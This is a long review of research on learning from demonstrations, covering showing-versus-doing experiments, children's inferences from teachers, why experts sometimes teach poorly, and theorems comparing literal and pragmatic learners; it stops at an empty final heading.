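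In the second experiment, people had more to teach. On a new grid, white tiles were harmless, and a yellow tile ended the round and paid 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Sixty people took part, and 58 provided usable data. After they had practised, the researchers told them which colours were safe. Half of them simply played. The other half played knowing that a partner would watch without seeing the points, then apply what they had seen to a different grid. The different grid matters because a partner who faced the same one could just copy the route.

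People who were only playing took short routes. People who were showing wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth over the border between two safe colours. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the playing group, and won about as many points. Careless players might wander too, so Ho and colleagues let the amount of noise in the ordinary planning model vary to fit the data. The teaching model still fit the showing group better, while the ordinary model fit the playing group better.

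They then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which looks for the reward weights that make the observed steps most probable and does not account for teaching. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. Ho and colleagues chart the distance between learned and true weights but don't report a number for the gain, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Still, it suggests that asking people to teach can help a literal learner without changing the learner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* later used the same data to examine whether the learner should also assume that it is being taught.

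The set-up made teaching easier because teachers could take extra steps on safe tiles without losing points. They also did not find out during the task whether the lesson had worked, so the experiment shows people's first guess at a good demonstration, not what they would do after watching a learner fail.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the 2016 model with the version that uses the weight κ to trade reward against a literal observer's belief at each step. Because that belief changes during the demonstration, the best move from a tile can be different on a second visit, which explains some of the long, repetitive routes that people took. When the researchers fitted this model to the tile data, including the observer's belief improved the fit for seven of the eight sets of rules in the showing group and for one of the eight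 in the doing group.

### Taking a risk to make a point

A wandering demonstrator might only be trying to show the observer more facts. *Communication in Action* includes an experiment designed to distinguish this from a subtler strategy, in which the demonstrator relies on the observer to consider why the demonstrator acted that way.

Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points. They lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried them over the next tile. The jumpers worked three times in four in some rounds (strong) and one time in four in others (weak). All 80 participants knew which kind they had. The 41 in the showing group also had a partner who would have to say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and these participants would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

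One successful jump raises an undecided observer's belief that the jumpers are strong from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 90. If observers learned only from whether jumps succeed, a demonstrator could provide the same evidence by jumping over harmless tiles. A demonstrator who tries to jump a red tile loses an average of 2.5 points if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak, so an observer who thinks about intentions will take the attempt itself as a sign that the demonstrator trusts the jumpers, even if the jump fails.

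The showing group made more jumps per round, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. Of the simulated demonstrators that Ho and colleagues compared, only the one planning for an observer who reasons about intentions made more risky jumps than one just doing the task. This is some of the best evidence that people teach by anticipating how a learner will interpret their actions. It also suggests a problem for imitation learning, because a system that copied these demonstrations would copy the risky jumps too.

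### What observers gain

The 58 people in the tile experiment produced 464 demonstrations. Ho and colleagues (2018) showed each one to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe and how confident they were. Some observers heard only that they would watch a partner. Others heard that the partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The researchers crossed these instructions with the two kinds of demonstration, so some observers believed a partner was teaching them when that partner had only been playing.

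Observers' accuracy depended more on how the demonstrator acted than on whether they believed the demonstrator was teaching. Watching a demonstration from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while believing that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied them by 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time, the first effect raises accuracy to about 82 per cent and the second to about 77 per cent.

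Observers' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 3.3 points when they saw a showing demonstration and by 3.6 points when they believed their partner was teaching. The belief raised confidence about as much as the better demonstration did, but it raised accuracy less. Ho and colleagues found no reliable sign that the belief helped more when it was true, or that it hurt when it was false.

In the jumper experiment, which had 320 observers, demonstrations from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. What observers were told about their partner's intent changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. Ho and colleagues point out that observers chose between only two possibilities, compared with eight in the tile task, and that the demonstrations themselves may have left little room for interpretation to help.

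A learner may be able to infer that it is being taught without being told. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that began unsure whether the demonstrator was trying to be informative. In both tasks, it judged the showing group's behaviour to be more deliberately informative than the doing group's. Loops and detours are therefore some evidence of intent to teach, at least for an observer with an accurate model of how people make them.

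### Praise and blame as messages

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. The learner can treat praise as a reward to collect or as a comment on its last action, and this can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a trainer who wants a dog to walk to a door gives it 1 point of praise for each step forward and half a point of blame for each step back. A dog that maximises its points will pace back and forth forever, gaining half a point with each pair of steps, while a dog that treats the feedback as comment will go to the door.

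Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) built a virtual animal-training task to find out what kind of learner people think they are training. In one experiment, people gave feedback on isolated actions, and in the other they trained an animal that learned over time. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports that a model in which people use feedback to comment on actions fitted both results better than one in which the learner maximises reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues developed the argument in a 2019 paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. An algorithm that tries to maximise its trainers' approval may therefore learn to pace back and forth to collect more of it.

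Adults also seem to think that a punishment works through what it communicates. Mott and Solomon (2025) asked adults to predict the behavior of people who misunderstood a punishment, believing it was aimed at their action when it was aimed at them as a person, or the reverse. The predictions followed what the punished people believed.

### The toy with four functions

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested whether young children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, as a pragmatic learner would. The researchers built a toy from coloured pipes. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection of the child's face, but none of these functions was obvious.

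In the first experiment, 85 children aged four to six played with the toy in a science museum. For 25 of them, an adult first said she would show them how her toy worked, then pulled a tube twice to make it squeak. Another 20 saw the same lesson, but the adult broke off at the end, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For a third group of 20, the adult said she had just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. The last 20 saw no demonstration. The adult then encouraged every child to play and figure out what the toy did.

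The second experiment, with 64 children, varied who the lesson was for. The adult taught the child directly, taught another child about two metres away, taught the child's parent at the same distance, or just said that she liked to make her toy squeak.

| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
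| Complete lesson | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | n/a | 1.15 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Lesson to the child | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Lesson to another child | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Lesson to a parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| Adult pleasing herself | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

The children behaved much like pragmatic learners. After a complete lesson from someone who seemed to know the toy, they tried less and found less. They had reason to think the lesson was unfinished when it was interrupted, and that the adult didn't know the toy when the demonstration was an accident. The overheard lessons fit the same account. Teachers choose examples to suit the pupil, so a child can learn more about what children need to know from a lesson for another child than from a lesson for a parent. Bonawitz and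 colleagues concede that children may simply have paid more attention to a strange child than to their own parent. However, children were equally likely to learn about the squeak in both cases, which is evidence against that explanation.

The inference was reasonable but wrong in this case, because the experimenter knew about the other three functions and had hidden them. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that teachers who know little about a subject let learners explore it before teaching them.

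The main result has held up fairly well. In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) repeated the first experiment with 77 two-year-olds in the United States, using a felt toy that suited smaller hands. Children spent 66 per cent of their playtime on the demonstrated function after a complete lesson, 48 per cent after an interrupted lesson and 47 per cent after an accidental demonstration.

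In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers and got more mixed results. Some children saw an adult demonstrate a function and say that this was how to play with the toy. Others found a function for themselves before the adult said the same thing. The first group tried 4.44 kinds of action on average and the second 5.75, close to the average of roughly 6.1 for children who had no such instruction. In this comparison, exploration narrowed only when the adult both demonstrated the function and commented on it.

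The results are mixed. The first group also found the fewest other functions. Its difference from children who had played without any intervention was significant, but its difference from the other experimental groups missed the stricter threshold that Zsoldos and Király had set for making two comparisons. A further analysis that pooled the groups linked the teacher's comment to fewer kinds of action, whether or not an adult had given a demonstration. Zsoldos and Király gave more weight to the direct comparisons between groups. They also had to replace ten children who would not or could not find a function on their own, which would be a practical problem for anyone hoping to rely on discovery.

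### When children stop trusting the omission

Children can notice that a teacher has left something out. In work by Hyowon Gweon and her collaborators, summarised by Shneidman and colleagues, a teacher demonstrates one function of a toy. Children rate the teacher higher if the toy has only that function than if it has four. When the same teacher then demonstrates one function of a new toy, children who saw the incomplete lesson explore the new toy more than children who saw the complete one.

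These children estimate something close to teaching skill and use that estimate to decide how much to infer from what the teacher leaves out. In Brown and Niekum's pragmatic learner, by contrast, an engineer has to set how confident the learner is that it is being taught.

Gweon's results also help with an ambiguity in the toy experiments. A child who sticks to the squeaker may believe that the toy does nothing else, that squeaking is the most enjoyable thing to do with it, or that adults disapprove of other uses. The first explanation best fits the finding that children rate a teacher lower for hiding functions. Shneidman and colleagues note that this evidence comes from children of about four and older, and that toddlers may be making a different inference. Similarly, when a demonstrator leaves out an action, a robot could infer that the action has no effect, that it is worse than the one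 shown, or that it is not allowed.

### Copying needless actions

Teaching can also make children copy more than they need to. In an experiment that Zsoldos and Király describe, an adult turns on a lamp with her head. Children are more likely to copy this if she first addresses them and draws attention to her action. Those who merely observe her tend to turn it on another way. Zsoldos and Király also cite studies in which children stuck to an inefficient method an adult had taught them even after seeing a better one in passing.

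Daphna Buchsbaum and colleagues (2011) found that children's copying of whole sequences of actions is influenced both by statistical evidence about which actions bring about the result and by whether the demonstrator is teaching. Ho and colleagues cite this study for the finding that children imitate more often when a teacher signals an intention to teach. This fits the pragmatic account, since a competent teacher would have skipped a pointless step.

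Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, offers a social explanation, in which children copy useless actions to identify and bond with their cultural group. This view makes it easier to explain why wording affects copying. According to the review *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children copy inefficient actions more faithfully, and pass them on more often, after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". The same child may have both motives. An AI system trained on human demonstrations has no cultural group to bond with, but it may still need to know which steps its demonstrators consider conventions and which they consider useful.

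### Natural pedagogy and its critics

The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely explain why children respond to teaching in this way with their influential theory of natural pedagogy. It holds that human communication is specialised for passing on cultural knowledge that a child could not work out by watching, such as what a tool is for. Adults show that they intend to communicate through ostensive signals, such as eye contact, pointing and the sing-song speech they use with babies. Children who receive these signals expect to learn something relevant that also applies beyond the present case.

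Ho and colleagues test their model on an experiment with magnets that illustrates this last expectation. Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman had an adult place a block called a "blicket" on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult did this by accident, on purpose without addressing the child, or on purpose after saying "Look, watch this". The children then received other blickets that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds whom the adult had addressed tried longest to pick up paperclips with them, while those in the other two groups behaved similarly to each other. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. Being addressed seems to have led the four-year-olds to conclude, wrongly, that blickets in general are magnetic.

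The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has challenged the claim that children are born with adaptations for being taught. She argues that their receptiveness to teaching develops from more general tendencies to bond with and learn from others, and that culture then shapes it.

*Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* (Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward, 2016) compared infants in the US with infants in Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults seldom teach small children explicitly. The infants were taught to use some objects and watched adults use others. The Mayan infants imitated no more after being taught than after watching. The US infants imitated more overall if they were taught on their first visit than if they watched first.

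Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues got a different result when they ran the toy experiment with slightly older children from Mayan villages and a US city. In this version the adult either taught the child or pressed the beeper absent-mindedly while talking on the phone. In both cultures, children who were taught spent more of their playtime on the beeper and tried fewer actions. Among the Mayan children, the effect of teaching grew with age. After a lesson, the younger half spent 49 per cent of their playtime on the beeper and the older half spent 85 per cent. Adults in these villages speak directly to children more often as the children grow, so experience might explain the change, though only 17 Mayan children received the lesson.

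*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* supports Csibra and Gergely's view, because some of its recordings show two- and three-year-olds using the signals of natural pedagogy with infants. This suggests that the behaviour does not depend on schools, but leaves open how much of it is innate.

The toy experiments also show that ostensive signals, such as eye contact and speech directed at the child, don't fully determine how widely children explore. Bonawitz and colleagues found that children explored widely after an interrupted lesson with plenty of these signals, and narrowly after a lesson that the adult gave to another child. They conclude that the signals are neither necessary nor sufficient, though they regard this as compatible with natural pedagogy, since signals usually do accompany teaching and the theory is mainly about infants. For a machine, the equivalent signal might be a button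 marked "I am teaching now". The result suggests that the machine should also check whether the person knows the task and finished the lesson.

### Showing compared with telling

All of these teachers had to act or react, but most human teaching also uses words. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) compared teaching by demonstration with teaching by language in an online game. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw the objects' shapes and colours but not their values. All teachers saw the values, but only some also saw the shapes and colours. Between rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or played the same level while the learner watched.

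Over ten rounds, the 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone had these average scores:

| Condition | Teacher sees what the learner sees | Teacher does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Players who had no teacher and saw only shapes and colours averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see those shapes and colours didn't help on average. Such a teacher could write only things like "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help on the next level. A good demonstration remains good even if the teacher doesn't know what the learner sees. These teachers all knew the value of every object, so the chat failed because they didn't know enough about the learner.

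Words worked better than demonstrations when the lesson was complicated. For example, when pink circles were the most valuable objects in the game, learners who had chatted with a teacher who saw the colours went for pink circles in particular, while learners who had watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested this difference directly by varying how complicated the rule was. In the simplest condition, one feature decided an object's value; for example, all blue objects might be good. Harder rules combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Among 208 pairs, performance fell with both chat and demonstration as the rules got harder, but it fell faster with demonstration. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, although the statistical evidence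 for this was weak. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the features from the teacher again made chat less effective but had little effect on demonstration.

Most teachers in these games taught by doing the task as well as they could, in contrast to the detours and loops of the tile experiments. In the second experiment of 2023, 75 per cent of demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest possible score for the level. The 2020 teachers scored about as well as people who could see the values and were playing for themselves, even though the teachers' points didn't count and they could pick up a bad object as a way of teaching.

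The time limit may explain part of the difference. Eight seconds gave teachers little time for a detour, whereas the people on the coloured tiles were not rushed. Teachers who could see the learner's shapes and colours aimed for the maximum score just as often as those who couldn't, so the difficulty of designing an informative detour without seeing them doesn't seem to explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a pragmatic learner would wrongly treat choices that only reflected the score as attempts to teach.

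Demonstrating was also easier than learning from a demonstration. With the harder rules, teachers who demonstrated rated the game easy, while their learners rated it hard. In the chat groups, teachers and learners agreed about the difficulty. An engineer who asks demonstrators whether a session went well might therefore get a misleading answer.

Rules about shape and colour are well suited to language, but demonstration might work better for teaching a pirouette or a surgical knot. Sumers and colleagues note that demonstration is common in dance, cooking, martial arts and medical training, even where specialists have plenty of words for what they do. In their study, learners also couldn't ask questions, and teachers couldn't talk while demonstrating, the way a cooking instructor would.

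The experiments with adults were limited by their small tasks and by their participants, who were mostly online workers playing for small bonuses, with a few minutes to get used to the task and no experience of teaching it. Nearly all the learners were human, and people can use a lifetime of watching others to guess what someone means by pacing back and forth over a purple tile. The IRL algorithm in the 2016 study had no such experience and still learned more from showing, but it only had to weight a few colours that the researchers had already chosen.

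## Experiments on whether experts make good teachers

In the experiments on showing and doing, the researchers told every teacher the right answer, but other researchers have compared teachers who differ in how well they know or perform the task. In one large series of studies, the best performers taught no better than anyone else. In another experiment, experts taught worse than beginners on one test and better on the next.

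### Advice and instruction from better performers

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) asked adults to play a game, such as a word scramble, and then give advice to later players, who did not know how well their advisers had done. Across the experiments, which had 8,693 participants, advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from the others, but the people who received it thought it had helped them more. The best performers had given more advice, and the players seem to have mistaken quantity for quality.

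ScienceBlog's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports two of the explanations Levari and colleagues suggest. Top performers may not be good at sharing what they know, and a long list may contain more advice than anyone can use. The Psychologist adds that players might have gained from the longer advice if they'd had more time to absorb it, which the studies did not test. The advisers were ordinary participants who had done well at a game, not people with years of training, so the result is good evidence that a high score is a poor guide to teaching skill, but weaker evidence about surgeons or chess masters.

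In *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners taught novices to wire an electronic circuit. The novices taught by beginners did better on that task and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

The blogger zenlex (2022), in *Expertise*, adds that the instructors made videos and that, after the first task, half the novices repeated it while the other half tried the new one. Novices who had learned from experts also improved more when they repeated the original task. This is weaker evidence for the experts than the result on the new task, because these novices had done worse the first time and had more room to improve. The experts also couldn't tell from a video they had made whether a novice was lost.

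Which group taught better therefore depended on the test. If the same holds for machines, an engineer who tests a system only on the tasks in its training data could underrate what it learned from experts.

### What experts expect beginners to find hard

In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would need to learn simple tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, an online-training company, the more expertise people had, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds called this the curse of expertise.

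She tried to make experts' predictions more accurate by asking them to think back to when they were learning and by giving them a list of problems that beginners often have. Neither worked. The experts misjudged how hard each step would be to learn, but they had not forgotten any steps, since they divided the task into as many as beginners did.

Beginners make a different mistake, which is to underestimate how quickly they will master something new. *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) reports this in six experiments on products that take some skill to use. People made the mistake after a first try because they did not realise how soon practice would make using the product automatic. A beginner can report what is confusing, but may be a poor judge of how long the confusion will last.

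Experts can also be wrong about the order in which people learn things. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee secondary teachers to judge how difficult pupils would find various algebra problems. Some were bare equations, such as 3x + 4 = 19. Others put the same problem in a story, such as finding how many £3 pens someone bought if the pens and a £4 notebook cost £19 in total.

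Nathan and Petrosino found that trainee teachers with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems. The pattern held regardless of the trainees' training programme or career plans. Pupils' results do not follow that order. Given a story problem that matches 3x + 4 = 19, a pupil who has never seen an x can take 4 from 19 and count how many threes are left, while someone fluent in algebra may see the story as an equation with an extra step of translation. Nathan and Petrosino call this the expert blind spot. Their study measured what trainees believed about pupils, not how well they taught, and trainees with more mathematics may also have differed in other ways.

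Nathan and colleagues (2001) blame the same flaw for the failure of New Math, a reform of the American school math curriculum in the 1950s and 1960s. Mathematicians had chosen the curriculum's basic concepts to show the logical structure of the subject, and they expected pupils to understand it once they saw that structure.

### Skills that experts cannot put into words

Practice can make a skill automatic, which is one reason an expert may teach it badly. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) gives the example of a tennis teacher demonstrating a serve. A pupil may get a more accurate picture by watching how the teacher throws her elbow back than from the teacher's analysis of her own serve. Schunn and Nelson (2006) note that much of what experts know is tacit and comes to mind only in the situation that calls for it, so they prefer studying experts at work to asking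 them to list what they know.

This problem affects explanations more than demonstrations. A recording of the serve contains the elbow movement even if the teacher can't describe it, and an expert can rate other people's serves without describing it. But a recording of actions can leave out what the expert noticed. A chapter from the National Academies Press quotes the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess masters and observed that experienced people immediately perceive things they once had to infer. A learner that sees only the master's moves has to work out which features of the board prompted them.

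### Abstract language

Experts who can describe a skill may do it in terms that a beginner can't use. In the wiring experiment, Hinds and colleagues found that experts made more abstract and advanced statements, and fewer concrete ones, than beginners did. Someone who doesn't know what a circuit is can't follow the instruction "Complete the circuit." Anyone can follow "Push the red wire into the hole beside the lamp," but that instruction only works on that board.

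The difference in wording could explain both results, since concrete steps suit the current task and a general concept also applies to the next one. Hinds and colleagues favour this explanation, but experts and beginners may also have differed in what they chose to cover, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of wording. Still, the explanation is consistent with the online games in which Sumers and colleagues found that words conveyed complicated rules better than demonstrations did.

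Learners may not recognise when a teacher's language is too advanced for them. In *Jargon Jinx*, children judged how well different teachers would explain how to repair an unfamiliar mechanism. Those aged six to nine overlooked that jargon, though it may signal expertise, means nothing to a pupil with no prior knowledge. This result and the players' misplaced faith in longer advice suggest that a learner's opinion of a teacher is a poor substitute for testing what the learner can do.

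### Wrong beliefs about the learner

A teacher who misjudges what a learner already thinks can give a clear answer to the wrong question. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) tested whether learning something makes a person worse at judging who else knows it. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of people would know each answer without studying it. They did this three times. The researchers got the true percentages from a separate group of 100 people.

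By the third round, the students had learned the answers. Their average estimate was less accurate than before, and they were worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. Both effects were small, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

Tullis and Feder found little support for the explanation that people make this mistake because they project their own knowledge onto others. A student who struggles with a question in the first round has a useful clue that others will struggle too, but loses that clue after learning nearly all the answers. The students relied less on their own experience as they learned, and their estimates did not improve when the researchers reduced that reliance further.

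If experts lack clues about beginners, telling them to set aside what they know will not help, but information about beginners should. Hinds's list of common problems provided such information, but it didn't help either. A general list may be too vague to show how long a particular step will take.

In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) asked whether teachers fail because they choose poor examples or because they choose good examples for the wrong learner. They used a picture of a machine that turns on when blocks B and E are both on top of it, whatever other blocks are there. They told 20 online workers this rule and asked each for 3 to 20 examples that would teach it to someone who knew nothing about the machine. The teachers gave 8.2 examples on average, and rated their confidence that a beginner would learn the rule at 6.05 out of 7.

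For each teacher, ten learners then saw the examples and predicted what the machine would do with each of the 31 possible combinations of five blocks. Half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The other half were right only 70.6 per cent of the time. Some of them thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that the blocks had to spell an English word, as B and E do, and the teachers had probably not considered these possibilities.

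To judge the examples separately from the learners, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated pragmatic learner. When this learner had only 30 simple rules to choose from, such as "B", "B and E" or "B or E", it gave the right rule a probability above 95 per cent after seeing the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers. With 120 rules, including some that mixed "and" with "or", it reached that level with the examples from only 5 teachers.

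For example, suppose a teacher demonstrates that B and E together turn the machine on, but that neither does alone. Among the simple rules, only "B and E" fits. But a learner who considers more complicated rules can't exclude "A, or B and E together", because the teacher hasn't shown what A does.

A teacher who foresaw this could still teach the rule with three examples, showing that B and E together turn the machine on, that all the blocks except B do not, and that all the blocks except E do not. No other rule made from "and" and "or" fits all three. Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers gave too little evidence against the alternatives, but choosing better examples could have helped as much as adding more.

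The researchers also tried a literal learner, which treated the examples as randomly chosen. With the simple rules, it assigned more than 95 per cent probability to the right rule for 13 teachers, compared with 15 for the pragmatic learner. With the larger set of rules, it reached that threshold for 2 teachers. It needed about one more example on average than the pragmatic learner, and the two did equally well when the researchers lowered the threshold to 50 per cent. Assuming that a teacher had chosen the examples therefore helped much less than considering the same range of rules as the teacher.

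In a second study, 200 new learners saw the same examples after seeing how two similar machines worked. Both machines depended only on which blocks were on top.

| Result among 200 learners | Target machine only | After two similar machines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the rule correctly | 104 | 150 |
| Knew that a combination of blocks mattered, but not which | 42 | 39 |
| Had the wrong kind of explanation | 45 | 7 |

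Average accuracy rose from about 85 to 92 per cent. Practice with similar machines could explain some of this, but the drop in errors was almost entirely in explanations of the wrong kind, as Aboody and colleagues had predicted. The introduction had narrowed the learners' ideas to those the teachers had in mind.

All the teachers knew the rule perfectly, with no less knowledgeable group for comparison. The experiment shows how a knowledgeable teacher can fail, but not whether the knowledge caused the failure. Aboody and colleagues suggest that teachers may guess a learner's ideas by remembering their own. If so, people who learned the rule most recently should teach it best. A similar mismatch between teacher and learner may arise when engineers train a small language model on the answers of a much stronger one.

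### When more knowledge helps

The beginners in the wiring experiment had learned to build the circuit before they taught it, so the experiment compared people who knew enough for the task with people who knew much more. The results so far therefore do not show that ignorance is an advantage in teaching. A beginner who had wired the circuit wrongly could have passed the mistake on.

Research in schools also links teachers' subject knowledge to pupils' results. Philip Sadler and colleagues (2013) gave the same multiple-choice science questions to 181 middle-school teachers and their 9,556 pupils, and asked the teachers to predict pupils' most common wrong answers. On questions without a common misconception, pupils learned more over the year if their teacher knew the right answer. On questions with a very popular wrong answer, pupils gained much more if their teacher could identify both the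 right answer and that wrong answer than if their teacher knew only the right one.

Sadler and colleagues compared existing classes, so other differences between teachers may explain part of the gains. But the pattern supports Shulman's distinction between knowing a subject and knowing how pupils misunderstand it. It also suggests that subject knowledge is enough by itself when learners have no strong wrong belief for the teacher to correct.

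Expertise also seems to be more useful when the learner must go beyond the lesson. A recent beginner's instructions may be better for a single circuit that will never change, but the wiring experiment suggests that a trainee who will go on to other circuits is better off with an expert, even if the first lesson goes badly.

### What a learner's response can correct

The teachers in Aboody and colleagues' experiment never saw a learner fail, and neither did the experts who recorded the wiring videos. Teachers do adapt when they can see how the learner responds. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, by Chen, Palacci and colleagues, reports two online experiments with 312 adults in which teachers chose examples to suit what the learners already knew and adjusted them in response to feedback.

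In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis model teaching as a series of decisions by a teacher who is unsure what the pupil knows. At each point, the teacher can ask a question or give an instruction.

Aboody and colleagues describe a study in which Michelene Chi and others had college students tutor eighth-graders on blood circulation for one and a half to two hours. Although the tutors could ask whatever they liked, they tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew and sometimes failed to notice or correct misconceptions.

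Part of the difficulty, as *Processing Probability Information in Nonnumerical Settings* points out, is that pupils with different misconceptions can give the same answer to a question. A pupil who correctly says that 0.4 is bigger than 0.35 may still think that shorter decimals are always bigger. Asking the pupil to compare 0.4 with 0.45 would reveal the misconception, but only a teacher who knows about it is likely to ask. Knowledge of common errors therefore makes feedback more useful.

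Levin, Hammer and Coffey (2009) argue that schools are partly to blame when teachers overlook pupils' thinking. In their view, teachers' attention to it depends on what they think a lesson is for, and institutions discourage them from using lessons to examine pupils' reasoning.

In six experiments, *Causal illusions in the classroom* finds that people who often see pupils succeed tend to credit the teaching technique, even when it has no effect. Suppose 80 of 100 pupils pass with a new technique and 80 of 100 pass without it. The technique makes no difference, but a teacher who uses it will still see most of them pass. To find out whether it works, the teacher would have to compare those pupils with others who learned without it.

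Feedback is most useful for correcting a teacher's mistaken beliefs about the learner. If an expert finds out that a novice doesn't understand "complete the circuit", she can point to the red wire instead. Feedback helps less when a tennis teacher cannot describe her own serve, because she may learn that her explanation failed but have no better one. It may not help at all when the teacher is wrong about the task. Someone who mistakenly believes that a robot must stay off the grass will see it keep to the pavement and conclude that the lesson worked.

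## Theorems and simulations on misjudging the demonstrator

A robot that watches someone keep to the pavement sees only the route they take, so it has to make assumptions about the person. It may misjudge whether they were trying to teach or how well they know the task.

### A ranking of four pairings

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan prove that a pragmatic learner with a performer never does better than a literal learner with a teacher. The theorem covers any game in which the person and the learner share one payoff, such as the accuracy of the learner's inference or the reward they earn together. It makes two assumptions:

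- Each learner responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. No learner does better with a performer than the literal one, or better with a teacher than the pragmatic one.
- With a literal learner, the teacher does at least as well as the performer. The teacher need not be ideal and can be irrational in any way that doesn't push the payoff below the performer's.

If U(person, learner) is the payoff, the proof takes three lines:

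1. U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal), by the first assumption.
2. U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(performer, literal), by the second.
3. U(performer, literal) ≥ U(performer, pragmatic), by the first again.

The walk past the grass gives a numerical check. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the truth. It is 0 for a learner that is certain and right, and 0.693 for one that stays at 50 per cent. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal learner believes "forbidden" with probability 2/3 and the pragmatic learner with probability 4/5.

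The pragmatic learner's average loss is 0.313 when the teacher crosses permitted grass three times in four. The grass is forbidden half the time, and the loss is then −ln(4/5), or 0.223. When the grass is allowed, the teacher still takes the pavement on one walk in four, for a loss of −ln(1/5), or 1.609. The average is therefore ½ × 0.223 + ½ × ¼ × 1.609 = 0.313.

| Learner | Demonstrator | Expected log loss |
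|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Teacher | 0.313 |
| Literal | Teacher | 0.340 |
| Literal | Performer | 0.477 |
| Pragmatic | Performer | 0.514 |

The last figure gets much worse if the learner expects a perfect teacher, who always crosses permitted grass. If the demonstrator is actually a performer, then a quarter of the time the learner is certain that permitted grass is forbidden, which makes its expected log loss infinite.

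An engineer can choose the learner but usually not the person, so the practical comparison is how much a wrong guess about the same person increases the loss. In the table, treating a teacher as a performer increases it by 0.027, and treating a performer as a teacher increases it by 0.037. The pragmatic learner therefore has the lower average loss only if more than about 57 per cent of people are teaching. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the second mistake is always worse, because its middle step compares different people.

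Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example where the literal learner has a serious weakness. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, two more will finish the shape, and the person moves next. Shape A needs the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot initially assigns probability b to shape A and the person puts a block at the side. A literal robot that expects a perfect performer raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, so the robot builds B, and nothing the person does on that turn can prevent it. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so it builds A.

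If people want A 3 times in 10, the literal robot always builds B and is right 70 per cent of the time, with both teachers and performers. The pragmatic robot is always right with a teacher, but only 65 per cent of the time with a performer, because half the performers who want B start at the side. These figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, but wrongly assuming the person is performing lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, while wrongly assuming they are teaching lowers it by only 5.

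Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where each goal can have its own action. They also argue that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. Control is a different standard from accuracy, and a performer can't use this control without knowing that the robot will treat a block as a message.

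### The ranking with real demonstrators

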